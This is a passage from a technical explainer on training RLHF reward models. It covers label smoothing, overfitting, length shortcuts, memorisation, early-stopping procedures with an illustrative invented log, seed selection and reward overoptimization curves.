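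Zhu and colleagues overstate the case when they call this imbalance the root cause of overfitting in reward models. Each of their options has its own score, but a reward model computes scores from text, so other pairs can correct a bad label. If annotators have rejected plenty of awkward notes, the model may give the rhyming note a low score despite its lucky win. The example fits best when a feature such as rhyme appears in only a few of a dataset's pairs. They also acknowledge in their conclusion that bias in the data may contribute as well as variance.

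Researchers tested whether real networks overfit in the same way, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They relabelled the pairs according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, treating its scores as the true rewards. They then trained new reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With the plain loss, these models began to overfit after one to two epochs.

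### Softening labels between epochs

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. Each label starts as the hard target 1 for the chosen response. After each epoch, the update is

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(Δ),

where Δ is the model's current score gap for the pair and β is 0.7 in the network experiments. The next epoch trains on the new soft labels.

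Suppose the model's reward for the polite note is 0.9 higher than for the threat after the first epoch. If the annotator chose the polite note, its label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.711 = 0.798. If the annotator chose the threat by mistake, the threat's label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.289 = 0.502. The mislabelled pair's gradient weight then drops from 0.711 to 0.213, so the mistake affects training much less in the second epoch. If the model's prediction stays the same, the next update lowers the threat's label to 0.353, which favours the polite note.

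With this method, the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. Zhu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a policy against the best checkpoint from each method. The policy trained against the plain reward model began to overoptimise within a few thousand steps, while the one trained against the smoothed model kept gaining true reward. Early stopping alone can't explain the difference, because the plain model also used its best checkpoint. On a second dataset, of summaries, the plain model's accuracy hardly dropped with more training, but the two policies still differed clearly in true reward.

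Zhu and colleagues found that it helped to return, at the end of each epoch, to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A loss curve produced this way can't rise very far, so its steady fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence is also limited because the labels came from a model that follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which human annotators don't.

The method can also erase real preferences if it runs too long. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for pairs on which annotators sometimes disagree, it settles only when all options have equal rewards and all labels are 0.5. This happens because the labels move towards the predictions while the predictions move towards an increasingly uncertain mixture of labels. For an isolated pair with a single label, the same equations settle at a finite reward gap, where the label and the prediction are equal. The method therefore removes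 the infinite gap in the three-option example, but if the single label is wrong, the gap can still favour the wrong option.

Zhu and colleagues also tried multiplying each pair's loss by the model's confidence in the label. This version has better theoretical properties, since the true reward gaps are one of its stationary points, but in preliminary experiments it did worse than the first version and still overfitted.

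### Pairs that share responses

A reward model can overfit within a single epoch if developers shuffle the pairs from all prompts together. When an annotator ranks K responses to a prompt, the ranking gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, and each response appears in K−1 of them. With nine responses, there are 36 pairs and each response appears in eight, so the model trains on each response eight times in one epoch.

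The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses also contain less information than 36 separate judgements. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds nothing new. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits.

OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that shuffling the comparisons made the reward model overfit in a single pass. The team instead kept all of a prompt's pairs together as one batch element, with the loss

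−(1 / (K(K−1)/2)) × the sum of log σ(Δ) over the prompt's pairs.

The model scores each response once, so nine responses need nine passes through the network instead of 72. All the comparisons for a prompt contribute to a single update. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Otherwise, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Lambert likewise describes the grouping as a way to reduce overfitting to individual prompts. Neither source gives accuracy figures for the two arrangements, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

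Datasets with one pair per prompt don't have this problem, but many recent ones reuse responses across pairs. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) paired every poor tutor response with all the better ones, which produced 52,540 comparisons, most of them easy. They kept a random 854 so that these comparisons wouldn't dominate training.

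### How much more data helps

More data makes memorisation harder, but validation accuracy improves slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of validation accuracy. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds only 3.3 points, and a gain of 5 points takes about 23 times as much data.

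Each doubling of model size added about 1.8 points on held-out pairs. If extra weights mainly helped models memorise labels, larger models should have done worse on these pairs, so the number of weights alone probably doesn't explain overfitting. A larger pretrained backbone has more capacity to memorise, but it probably also starts with better features, and with limited training the benefit of those features can outweigh the added risk of memorisation.

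When the preference dataset is very small, using a larger reward model doesn't help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on the loss of random guessing, which is about 0.693. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to get past this point. A loss near 0.693 doesn't mean that accuracy was near 50%.

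The threshold may also depend on the models and the measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each one for best-of-N sampling. The researchers measured the "gold" reward, which stands in for true quality, and took its highest value over all tested N up to 8,192. A smooth curve fits the results down to 600 comparisons. The best fit, with an R² of 0.992, is

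peak gain = a + b√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. Under this formula, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 adds about three quarters as much as doubling it from 600 to 1,200.

A fit with plain log M, in which each doubling of M adds the same amount, is almost as good, with an R² of 0.990. These results can't distinguish the two fits, but they rule out gains proportional to M, since that fit has an R² of only 0.571. The peak is an optimistic measure because finding it requires the gold reward, which developers don't have for real preferences.

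### Random errors, systematic errors and small curated sets

Reward models tolerate random label errors better than the separability argument implies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports the same growth with data even when 33.6% of the labels are flipped. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly corrupted 25% of the labels used to train their ordinal model, its RewardBench average fell from 84.3 to 80.4. Accuracy fell faster at 75% corruption, and the loss was severe only at 100%.

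Random flips usually leave the right order in place if many pairs share the relevant features. Suppose everyone prefers polite notes to threats, but 33.6% of the labels are flipped. Across many pairs, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.664/0.336) = 0.68, still in favour of the polite notes. The flips do make learning less efficient. For close preferences, a label this noisy carries about a ninth as much information as a clean one, because the noise multiplies the information by (1 − 2 × 0.336)², or 0.108.

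This protection fails if the errors have a pattern. If tired annotators pick the longer answer, their mistakes all train the model to favor length, and more labels from them reinforce that bias. Tests that corrupt labels at random therefore probably overstate how well reward models cope with human mistakes.

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing doubtful labels from training can also lower accuracy. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes the less drastic approach of weighting training examples to suit a target dataset. The paper argues that preference data suit this approach because they are noisy, come from diverse sources and often rely on language-model judges.

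Petukhova and Kochmar compared small targeted data with larger mixtures in their work on maths tutors. Their first training set has 2,979 pairs, which they ordered using existing quality ratings and their own weights for each quality. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to improve or worsen tutor responses in specific ways, which gave 11,346 synthetic pairs in fifteen groups. They tested on 414 pairs based on human preferences.

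| Training data | Pairs | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered by ratings | 2,979 | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| All synthetic pairs | 11,346 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Both sets | 14,325 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Ratings, plus edits that identify the mistake better | 3,812 | 74 | 70 | 70 |
| Ratings, plus edits that address the misconception better | 3,812 | 74 | 69 | 68 |

The smallest model scored 5 points higher when trained on 3,812 pairs than when trained on all 14,325. It also beat Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 64. Skywork-Reward-V2 had far more training data, but the data weren't specific to tutoring, so the comparison favours a specialised model.

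The 5-point gain needs replication. It appears with only one of the three backbones, and the two groups in the table are the best of fifteen that the researchers tried on the same test set. The significance tests (p = 0.018 and p = 0.047) don't account for that selection. The study gives stronger evidence that adding pairs can fail to help than that any particular small set is best.

### Length and other shortcuts

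A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in a dataset without being the reason for them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied one possible shortcut, response length, with 7-billion-parameter Llama reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). Always choosing the longer response is 55.7% accurate on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

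The trained models' rewards correlated with length much more closely than these figures suggest. Singhal and colleagues measured the linear correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt. They also tried two changes to the data. Length balancing removes pairs until the chosen response is longer by a given amount about as often as it is shorter by that amount. Random pairing adds pairs in which a response to the given prompt is preferred over a response to a different prompt.

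| Data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 0.72 | 70.0 | 0.55 | 80.0 | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6 | −0.13 | 61.9 | −0.09 | 73.1 | 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5 | 0.35 | 72.6 | 0.37 | 80.0 | 0.43 |

Length can correlate strongly with the score even when its effect on the score is small. If the longer response wins 55.7% of the time, a model given only which response is longer does best by scoring that response just 0.23 higher. But if the model has learned little else, even this small effect accounts for most of the variation in its scores. The WebGPT model's accuracy of 61.5% suggests that it had learned little else, and with balanced data it did only slightly better than guessing.

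Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap for every training pair from the second epoch onwards. For most pairs, the average gap stayed near zero. In the overwhelming majority of pairs that the model confidently misordered, the annotators had chosen the shorter response. Length is easy to detect and slightly useful on many pairs, so its effect accumulates across training, while subtler features may appear in too few pairs to have as much influence.

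Length can also indicate quality, because a longer answer may contain more information, but it is a problem when the model rewards length that adds nothing. Reinforcement learning against the WebGPT reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

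In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) study memorisation and shortcuts together. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability of its correct label across models trained with the pair, minus the average across models trained without it. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.3.

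Verhoeven and colleagues applied this method to two datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs). The model assigned most pairs a high probability whether or not it had trained on them, so strong memorisation was rare. It occurred mostly on pairs that users rated as very different in quality. Training on these pairs raised the model's confidence in the right answer, but when a pair was left out of training, the size of the quality difference had little effect on that confidence. The researchers consider this a poor use of capacity, because a good model should recognise obvious cases without having seen them and memorise only the exceptions.

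We would expect this from a loss that keeps falling as the gap widens on pairs already in order. On PRISM, however, the training objective used the strength of each user's preference, which may have widened the gaps on those pairs. The Community result is better evidence because the same pattern appeared there even though the objective didn't include preference strength.

PRISM's responses come from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response was the strongest predictor of the reward model's behaviour. The reward model had learned to favour the styles of models that people usually preferred. When one of these models wrote the worse response, the reward model often got the pair wrong unless it had trained on that pair. On Community, memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom were recruited in a second round. Verhoeven and colleagues also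 found that length and compliance with the request influenced the reward model's judgements of unseen pairs too much. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with a larger Llama backbone.

### What a validation set from the same source can miss

Memorised noise and shortcuts affect validation loss differently. Memorising that one annotator chose a threat by mistake doesn't help the model on new pairs. As the model fits more such mistakes, training loss falls while validation loss rises, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary held-out pairs can reveal this, provided the noisy cases aren't as rare as option 3 in their example.

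A shortcut that works in both the training and validation data improves the results on both. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs in each set, and a model gets 85% of those pairs right but only 42.5% of the pairs where the shorter response was chosen. Its overall accuracy is 68%, and both losses may fall smoothly throughout training, even though the model does worse than chance on the second group. Splitting the data by prompt or by user doesn't help, because the same preference for length appears in both sets. Verhoeven and colleagues split their data by user, and the reward model could still use the styles of the 21 language models on unseen pairs.

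Remedies for memorised noise can leave a shortcut in place or strengthen it. More pairs from the same source improve the model's estimate of how often longer responses win, but don't teach it to ignore length. Iterative data smoothing could make the problem worse, because if the model favours length, smoothing will shift labels towards the longer response even where annotators correctly chose the shorter one. Developers need pairs that break the link between length and preference, such as short good answers against long bad ones, or a test set from another source.

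A reward model's validation accuracy can fall when it relies less on a shortcut such as length, even if the policy trained against it improves. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 61.9%. Yet the policy trained against it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred them to the original policy's answers 57% of the time. Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favour longer answers, which would make the result more striking. On RLCD, however, balancing barely reduced the correlation with length, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons.

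## How long to train: one epoch, validation checks and early stopping

The simplest way to limit memorisation is to keep the reward model's training short. Most developers fix the run in advance at one epoch, so the model trains on each pair only once. Malik and colleagues describe this as common practice and list InstructGPT and Llama 2 among the projects that followed it.

Training for a single epoch also keeps the training loss informative. Training code computes the loss on a batch before it updates the weights, so during the first epoch every loss is computed on pairs the model hasn't trained on. If the pairs don't share prompts or responses, the training loss is then almost as good a measure of performance on new pairs as the validation loss. From the second epoch onwards, the training loss can fall just because the model is memorising the pairs.

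### Published recipes

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on the company's 111-billion-parameter language model, describes a reward model trained in two stages, each on different data. The table compares its settings with those of OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, the Nemotron-Cascade reward model and the models that Singhal and colleagues trained to study length. The learning rates shown are peak values.

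| Reward model | Backbone | Training pairs | Batch | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, smaller model | 1.3B | about 64,000 | 64 | 0.000015 | 1 |
| OpenAI summarisation, larger model | 6.7B | about 64,000 | 64 | 0.000005 | 1 |
| Singhal and colleagues | 7B | 18,000 to 100,000 | 4 | 0.00001 | usually 1 to 2 |
| Cohere, first stage | not reported | about 4 million | 1,024 | 0.00004 | 1 |
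| Cohere, second stage | not reported | about 350,000 | 16 | 0.000003 | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, Nemotron-Cascade | 72B | 82,000 | 256 | 0.000002 | 1 |

The amount of training in one epoch varies widely between recipes. One epoch takes about 320 updates in the Nemotron-Cascade recipe and about 3,900 in Cohere's first stage, where the peak learning rate is also 20 times as high. Multiplying updates by peak learning rate gives a rough measure of how far the weights can move, and the result is more than 200 times as large for Cohere's run. A developer who copies the number of epochs from a recipe should therefore also check its batch size and learning rate.

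Larger models tend to have lower learning rates. OpenAI trained its larger model at a third of the smaller one's rate, and the 72-billion-parameter model has the lowest rate in the table. Cohere's first stage has the highest, but its batch of 1,024 averages out much of the noise in each update, which makes larger steps safer.

### The evidence on a second epoch

Cohere gives the strongest warning against repeating data. It found that its reward models memorised heavily and that performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same pairs, so it followed the first pass with new data. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality samples, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality samples, with a smaller batch and a much lower learning rate. If the ensemble's label contradicted the human annotation, the team moved that pair to the first stage.

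Cohere trained on soft labels, but these still let the model become very confident on pairs with the most trusted labels. Those pairs had a target of 0.999, for which the loss is lowest at a gap of 6.9, and a model can memorise a pair quite thoroughly before its gap gets that wide. Soft labels restrain the model most on tied pairs, which had a target of 0.5.

Cohere doesn't report how large the collapse was, and it's unclear how much of it came from the learning rate, since a second pass at 0.00004 would fit the pairs much more closely than one at 0.000002. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, which is a good result for the two-stage recipe but doesn't show that a second epoch at a lower learning rate would have failed.

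Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also tried longer schedules for the Nemotron-Cascade reward model and got the best results from a single epoch, again without publishing the comparison. In NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2 work, validation loss rose sharply when training went past one epoch. Zhu and colleagues cite InstructGPT for a similar rise in test loss, and saw their own smaller models overfit after one to two epochs.

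Singhal and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They set no fixed limit and trained each reward model until its accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one to two epochs. They also trained some models for five epochs to study how the scores changed during training, and report that accuracy did not fall significantly. But their held-out set for WebGPT had only about 1,600 pairs, so a drop of one or two percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

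Malik and colleagues tested the one-epoch rule on a larger scale. They trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs at learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.00002, and concluded that training for more than one epoch can help. They also cite earlier projects that got strong results from two or more epochs, including Skywork-Reward. They list HelpSteer2-Preference under both one epoch and multiple epochs, probably because its team trained a ratings model as well as Bradley-Terry models.

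Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. The HelpSteer2 and InstructGPT warnings are about loss, while Singhal and colleagues watched accuracy and Malik and colleagues scored their models mainly by accuracy on RewardBench 2. A second epoch tends to widen the score gaps, which can raise the loss while accuracy stays the same or improves. This doesn't explain the Nemotron-Cascade result, because that team selected its reward models mainly by RewardBench accuracy.

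The learning rate may explain some of the rest. Three epochs at 0.000001 add up to the same total learning rate as one epoch at 0.000003, so an extra epoch may help simply because the first one moved the weights too little. The labels may also matter, because GPT-4o labelled most of Malik and colleagues' pairs. Labels from a single model are probably more consistent than labels from a pool of annotators, which would leave fewer noisy labels to memorise.

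One epoch is a sensible default, especially when developers train all the weights of a large backbone. On a small dataset, though, a second epoch takes so little time that it is worth testing. Singhal and colleagues trained for one epoch on the 18,000 WebGPT pairs in about an hour on two GPUs. Some 2026 work trains for much longer. Afsharrad and colleagues used eight epochs in their study of preference strength, but a run that long needs a validation curve to justify it.

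### What a single gradient step learns

Zhu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why short training works. They return to the example in which annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. Suppose all three scores start at zero. The model then gives every outcome a probability of 0.5, so each comparison has the same gradient weight. Every win raises the winner's score by a fixed amount and lowers the loser's by the same amount. After one step of gradient descent, the difference between the scores of options a and b is

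α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)],

where α is the learning rate with the constant factors absorbed into it. Each option's score is proportional to its net wins. With 731 wins for option 1 and 269 for option 2, the totals are:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Net wins if option 1 wins the single comparison | +463 | −462 | −1 |
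| Net wins if option 3 wins the single comparison | +461 | −462 | +1 |

Option 1 comes first whichever way the single comparison went, which isn't true at the minimum of the loss.

The single step also misplaces option 3, which ends up about halfway between options 1 and 2 even though it has the same true reward as option 2. A rarely compared option stays near its starting score, which puts it below frequent winners and above frequent losers. This is closer to a lack of movement than to a penalty on rarely compared options, which is how Zhu and colleagues describe it.

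Counting net wins can also favour an option just because annotators saw it more often. Suppose option A beats a reference answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, and option B beats the same answer in 9 of 10. A has 20 net wins and B has 8, so a single step ranks A first. Training to the minimum gives A a lead of 0.41 over the reference and B a lead of 2.20, so it ranks B first, which is more plausible.

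An epoch contains hundreds of steps, not one, so the theorem alone doesn't justify a full epoch, but following the three scores for more steps gives more support. With plain gradient descent on the average loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between options 1 and 2 reaches 0.9, close to its true value of 1, after about 55 steps. If option 3 won its single comparison, its score takes about 6,000 steps to overtake option 1's. Between those two points, the model has learned the common comparison well, and the unlucky label hasn't yet changed which option comes first.

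That window may be narrower in practice. Because Adam rescales each parameter's update, its first step moves all three scores by about the same distance. If option 3 won, it would tie with option 1 after that step. Reward models also compute scores from shared weights instead of storing one per response, so neither calculation applies to them exactly. Features that appear in many pairs probably still change the scores earlier than features that appear in few.

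Stopping early is therefore better at limiting some errors than others. It limits the influence of an odd label on a rhyming note, because few other notes rhyme. It does not prevent a preference for length, which appears in thousands of pairs and is learned early. It can also end training before the model learns a rare but genuine sign of quality. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models took longer to converge on some of the datasets they had altered to weaken the link between length and preference, so a strict one-epoch limit could make such a remedy look worse than it is.

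### A stopping procedure

With early stopping, the developer uses validation results to decide when to end training instead of fixing its length in advance. The developer first divides the data by prompt into training, validation and test sets. Suppose a project uses 32,000 pairs for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final test. With 64 pairs per batch, an epoch takes 500 steps. The developer allows at most two epochs and evaluates the model every 125 steps, for up to eight evaluations.

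Scoring a pair without updating the weights takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so eight passes over 2,000 validation pairs add about 8% to the computation for the two epochs. Evaluating only at the end of each epoch would take less computation but would miss the best point if it fell mid-epoch.

The rule also needs a patience, which is the number of evaluations in a row that may fail to beat the best result before training stops. With validation loss as the measure and a patience of 2, the procedure is:

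```
best  = infinity
fails = 0
for step = 1 to 1000:
    train on the next batch
    if step is a multiple of 125:
        v = average loss on the validation pairs
        if v < best:
            best  = v
            fails = 0
            save the checkpoint
        else:
            fails = fails + 1
            if fails == 2: stop training
load the saved checkpoint
measure its loss and accuracy once on the test pairs
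```

The invented log below for this project runs to the end of the second epoch so that we can compare different stopping rules. Each training loss is the average since the previous evaluation.

| Step | Epochs completed | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.25 | 0.662 | 0.640 | 63.1% |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.629 | 0.612 | 66.4% |
| 375 | 0.75 | 0.606 | 0.598 | 68.0% |
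| 500 | 1.00 | 0.594 | 0.591 | 68.9% |
| 625 | 1.25 | 0.521 | 0.597 | 69.3% |
| 750 | 1.50 | 0.508 | 0.611 | 69.6% |
| 875 | 1.75 | 0.497 | 0.628 | 69.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.490 | 0.634 | 69.2% |

The training and validation losses stay close together in the first epoch. When the second epoch begins, the training loss drops from 0.594 to 0.521 while the validation loss rises slightly. A sudden drop in training loss between epochs is a clear sign of memorisation, because the only change at that point is that the model is training on pairs it has already seen.

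If the developer judges by validation loss, the best evaluation is at step 500. The next two are worse, so training stops at step 750 and the developer restores the checkpoint from step 500. If the developer judges by accuracy, the best evaluation is at step 750. The next two are no better, and by then the run has reached its limit, so the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 750.

The accuracy difference between these two checkpoints is 0.7 points, or 14 pairs out of 2,000. If the checkpoints disagree on 200 of the pairs, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 ± 1.4 points, so the later checkpoint may be no more accurate. If the per-pair differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the difference in loss is 0.020 ± 0.013, which excludes zero.

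Rescaling the scores shows whether the higher loss comes from overconfidence or from worse ordering of the pairs. Suppose dividing the later checkpoint's scores by 1.3 lowers its validation loss to 0.589, and the best constant for the earlier checkpoint lowers its loss to 0.590. The two checkpoints order the pairs about equally well, and the later one is overconfident. Either would work for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

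The earlier checkpoint is still the better choice. Its probabilities need almost no correction, and it has had less time to fit rare mistakes that would barely show up in a validation set of this size. Loss is the better default measure for stopping because it reflects small changes on every pair, while accuracy changes only when a pair's reward gap crosses zero. Accuracy is worth recording too, because a few very confident errors can dominate the loss.

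A patience of 1 is risky because evaluations are noisy. If a model's true accuracy rises by 0.5 points between two evaluations, and the two checkpoints disagree on 150 of the 2,000 pairs, chance will hide the improvement about one time in five. A very long patience wastes computation but does little other harm, provided the developer goes back to the best checkpoint. Keeping the last checkpoint instead would undo the benefit, since in this log it has a higher loss than any but the first.

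The last step is to test the chosen checkpoint on pairs that were not used to choose it. Suppose the checkpoint from step 500 gets 68.1% on the test pairs, slightly below its validation accuracy. A developer who then tries step 750 on the same pairs, hoping for a better result, is using the test set as a second validation set. Zhu and colleagues selected checkpoints by validation loss and plotted the loss on test pairs that they used for nothing else. Singhal and colleagues reported accuracy on the same held-out pairs they used to decide when to stop training, so their figures are probably a little high.

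### Learning-rate schedules and unfinished runs

The checkpoint at step 500 of a two-epoch run is not the model that a one-epoch run would have produced, even though both have trained on the same 32,000 pairs once. The reason is the learning rate. Cohere's first stage and OpenAI's summarisation models both used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve. If it falls to zero by the end of the run, the rate at step t of a run with T steps is

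½ × peak rate × (1 + cos(πt/T)).

Halfway through a 1,000-step run, the learning rate is still half its peak. At the end of a 500-step run, it is zero.

| At step 500 | 1,000-step run | 500-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Current learning rate | 50% of peak | 0% of peak |
| Learning rate 50 steps earlier | 58% of peak | 2% of peak |
| Total so far, in steps at the peak rate | 409 | 250 |

The checkpoint from the longer run has had 64% more total learning rate, so its weights could have moved further, but it hasn't had the final phase of small steps. Each batch moves the weights to fit its own few pairs, and at a high learning rate these updates leave the weights scattered around a good solution. As the rate falls, the scatter shrinks, and this alone often improves validation loss noticeably near the end of a run.

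After finding the best loss at step 500, the developer should therefore train again from the start with a schedule that ends at step 500, and compare the new model with the saved checkpoint on the validation set. If the new model does better, as it often will, the developer should use it in the final test. The developer can also keep the learning rate constant for most of training and then lower it quickly over a short final stretch. That stretch can start from any saved checkpoint, so the length of the run doesn't have to be fixed at the beginning.

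The validation curve can flatten near the end of a one-epoch run only because the learning rate is close to zero and the weights have almost stopped changing, even if the model could still learn more. Testing whether longer training would help requires a second run with a longer schedule.

Short trial runs can also lead a team to choose the wrong starting model. Wang and colleagues compared reward models that started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with ones that started from WorldPM, a Qwen2.5-72B model further trained on about 15 million preferences. The WorldPM versions were ahead early in training, but the Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct versions caught up and finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, at 95.2% against 94.1%.

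### Choosing among seeds and learning rates

Learning rate and training length affect each other, so developers need to choose them together. For each of its summarisation reward models, OpenAI tried at least seven learning rates, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and three to ten random seeds. The seeds mattered partly because the order of the training data affected the results.

A search this large can inflate the winner's validation score considerably, even when all the models share one validation set. Suppose ten equally good reward models are tested on the same 2,000 pairs, and any two of them disagree on 15% of the pairs. The best of the ten will appear about 0.9 points more accurate than it is. If a team tried all 70 combinations of seven learning rates and ten seeds, the overestimate would be about 1.5 points. Keeping the best of eight checkpoints from every run adds only a little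 more, because checkpoints from the same run make very similar mistakes.

Seeds usually differ in quality too, so some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the validation set adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of ten seeds will then score about 1.5 points above the average on validation, but only about 1 point above it on new pairs from the same source, because the other half point was luck. Trying several seeds is still worthwhile in this case.

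The inflation matters most when developers compare recipes. If a team tries ten seeds with a new loss and one with the old loss, the new loss can score 1.5 points higher even when the two are equally good. A fair comparison uses the same number of seeds and learning rates for both recipes and reports the average over seeds. The same applies to comparing one epoch with two, and each length needs its own search over learning rates because the best rate for one epoch is likely to be too high for two.

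## Whether held-out accuracy predicts good policy training

A reward model can order most held-out pairs correctly and still give inaccurate scores to the responses that a policy trained against it ends up generating. The held-out responses resemble the ones annotators labelled, but training moves the policy away from these and towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses whose scores are too high.

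### How selection finds a reward model's errors

Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. This reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly. If best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, that response's score averages 2.50, but its true quality averages 1.25. The rest is error, because a response is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. A perfect reward model would pick a response with a true quality of 1.77 on average.

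In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use the same assumptions to relate accuracy to the share of a score gain that reflects a real gain in quality. They solve their equations numerically, but the share also has a closed form, sin²(π(a − ½)), where a is the accuracy against true quality.

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of a score gain that is real |
|---|---|
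| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

In this simple case, true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes the same point and concludes that such noise can't explain why true quality eventually falls. It more likely falls because the policy starts producing responses outside the range where the reward model was accurate. Suppose the training notes to the neighbour contain one "thanks" or none, and annotators prefer the notes with one. The reward model may then give an even higher score to a note with six. No validation pair would reveal this, because such notes first appear during policy training.

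### The rise and fall of true quality

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against one early reward model, varying the penalty that limited how far each policy drifted from the SFT model. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with human-written references. Policies that drifted a little wrote better summaries than the SFT model. With more drift, annotators' preference for the summaries fell while the reward model's predictions stayed high, and with the most drift, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The team also tried selecting summaries by ROUGE, a simpler measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model.

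Collecting human labels at every stage of training is expensive, so OpenAI's 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. OpenAI treated this model's scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs. OpenAI then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies.

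The team measured how far a policy had moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of log(new probability / old probability). With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's change from its starting value followed two curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the rate at which it declines. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β), and it returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

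For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Few developers sample that many, so best-of-N is fairly safe in practice. The team chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

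Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop sooner, though the team warns that this result may depend on the settings they used. Training the proxy for four epochs instead of one didn't change the gold score, while four times as much data raised it substantially.

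Later work reproduced the general pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found similar trends with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but saw a clear decline under best-of-N only after mislabelling 25% of the pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic when GPT-4 judged quality. Both papers, like OpenAI's 2022 study, measured quality with a model, so there is less evidence that the exact curves hold for human preferences than that quality rises and then falls.

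### Policies from reward models with similar accuracy

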